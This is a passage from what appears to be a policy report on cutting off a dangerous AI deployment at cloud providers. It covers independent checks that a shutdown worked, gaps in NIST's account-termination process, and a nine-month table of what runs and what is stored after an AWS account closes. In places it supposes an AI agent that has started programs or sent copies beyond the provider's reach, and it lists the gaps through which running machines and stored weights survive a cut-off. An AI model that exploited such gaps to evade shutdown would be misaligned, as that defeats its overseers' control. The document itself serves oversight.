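OpenAI's stop acts on the model's output, so a program that an agent has already written and started might keep running if it doesn't need the model. Stopping the machine would end that program too. The 35-second figure applies only to research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to customers.

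If the developer is cooperative, an official should first ask it to stop the model, then have the provider stop the machines. If the developer is unwilling, or its control system may be under attack, the official should send the request straight to the provider.

### Checks that do not rely on one console

A console, the website where customers or staff manage machines, can show outdated information and may cover only one account or region. Checks that use different sources are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

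| Check | Sign of success | False sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Instance state | Every machine is stopped or deallocated | The list leaves out a region or an account |
| Metered usage | No GPU-hours after the stop | The provider has stopped charging, but the machines are on |
| Network traffic | No traffic in or out | An isolated machine is still training a model |
| Requests to the service | Every request fails | Only the front end has stopped |
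| Confirmation from each region | A stop time for each machine | The provider confirms only that the account is closed |

The instance list is the quickest check, but whoever reads it should compare it with a list made before the cut-off. The example deployment had eight machines, so eight should appear as stopped. If the new list shows four stopped machines and nothing else, the other four may be in a region that the page doesn't display.

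For metered usage, the provider's hourly record of GPU use is a better guide than the bill, which may leave out a suspension or include reserved machines that are off. Daily totals can hide a machine that someone missed, as this calculation for the example deployment shows. It assumes that seven of the eight machines stop at noon:

Normal day: 64 GPUs × 24 hours = 1,536 GPU-hours

Before noon: 64 GPUs × 12 hours = 768 GPU-hours

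After noon: 8 GPUs × 12 hours = 96 GPU-hours

Total for the day: 768 + 96 = 864 GPU-hours

Usage has fallen by 44%, which looks much like a shutdown at midday, but the hourly record would show eight GPU-hours in every hour after noon, when it should show none. Usage records can arrive late, so an official should check them again the next day.

A lack of network traffic is weak evidence on its own that a deployment has stopped, especially after someone has blocked the traffic. It is more useful alongside the usage record, because a model training on an isolated machine sends no traffic but still uses GPU-hours.

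Anyone can send test requests to the service without the provider's help. The tester should try each region's address as well as the public one, and should use a request that needs a fresh answer, since some services return saved answers to common questions. Even if every request fails, an agent may still be working through a saved task list.

The last check is to ask the provider which machines the account had at noon and when each one released its hardware. Confirmation that the account is closed doesn't answer this. The answer should cover every region and any separate account in GovCloud or China.

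None of these checks will find a machine in an account that nobody has listed. Investigators can look for such accounts by searching the logs for other accounts that read the operator's storage, and by asking the provider which accounts share the operator's payment card.

Some signs that a cut-off failed can also be false. CloudTrail may deliver new records after an AWS account closes, even though the model is off. If the service answers again, the reply may come from the standby copy at the second provider rather than the closed account. On Azure, two screens can show different statuses for the same virtual machine. In *Is virtual machine really really deallocated?*, a Microsoft employee attributed this to a delay in updating.

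Checks should take place soon after the stop, some hours later and the next day. A machine that was off at the first check may have restarted by the second if someone missed an Auto Scaling group.

### When an account termination fails

*Terminate an Account* (2010), a working document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a provider ends a customer's account. The provider sends the customer a notice that explains the reason, how to avoid termination and how to recover data. It may freeze the account in the meantime. It then carries out the customer's wishes for the data, if they are legal and the customer can pay. Finally, it confirms the termination, deletes the customer's payment details and revokes the customer's credentials.

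The document gives one failure condition: the customer corrects the problem, for example by paying a late bill, so the termination doesn't happen. This is a good result for both sides in an ordinary dispute, but a failure if the unpaid bill was only a pretext for stopping a dangerous model.

NIST's sequence is also too slow for an emergency because the customer keeps its credentials until the end unless the provider chooses to freeze the account. For a dangerous AI system, the provider should be required to freeze the account before any discussion of the data.

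NIST's scope excludes customers who have several accounts or who open a new one after losing the first. Deleting the payment details from a closed account makes it harder to spot a new one opened by the same customer. A provider that ends an account over dangerous conduct should keep enough information to recognize the customer, as far as privacy law allows.

The cut-off of an AI deployment has failed, at least in part, if any machine is still running, a key still works, another account can read the stored weights, or an outside copy of the model starts running. The person in charge should check for each of these before reporting that the model is off.

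### The example deployment over nine months

The table at the end of this section follows the example deployment after its operator closes an AWS account at noon. It assumes that:

- nobody stops the machines first; those in the first region stop after five minutes and those in the second after four hours
- the operator keeps 60 nightly snapshots, and none of them expire
- the operator pays its final bill within 30 days but doesn't reopen the account
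- nobody imposes a legal hold or deletes the encryption keys
- the operator leaves its office copy and its standby copy unused

If the operator had stopped the machines before closing the account, as recommended above, nothing would have been running at ten minutes. The stored copies would have been the same.

If Google had instead suspended the operator's project for breaking its policies, and the shutdown were as fast as Railway's, all 64 GPUs would be off within about 20 minutes, but the weights would still be in storage after nine months.

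| Time after AWS closure | What runs | What AWS stores | What the operator can restore | What is out of AWS's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Four copies on 32 GPUs | Two disks and 60 snapshots | All saved data, by reopening the account | Office and standby copies; anything an agent has sent or started elsewhere |
| 4 hours | Nothing | Two disks and 60 snapshots | All saved data, by reopening the account | The same, plus anything the second region sent out before it stopped |
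| 30 days | Nothing | Two disks and 60 snapshots | All saved data, because the operator paid in time | Office and standby copies; anything that left earlier |
| 90 days | Nothing | Two disks and 60 snapshots, until AWS begins deletion | All saved data, until permanent closure | Office and standby copies; anything that left earlier |
| 9 months | Nothing | Probably no weights, though AWS publishes no completion date | The model, from an outside copy; nothing from AWS | Office and standby copies; anything that left earlier |
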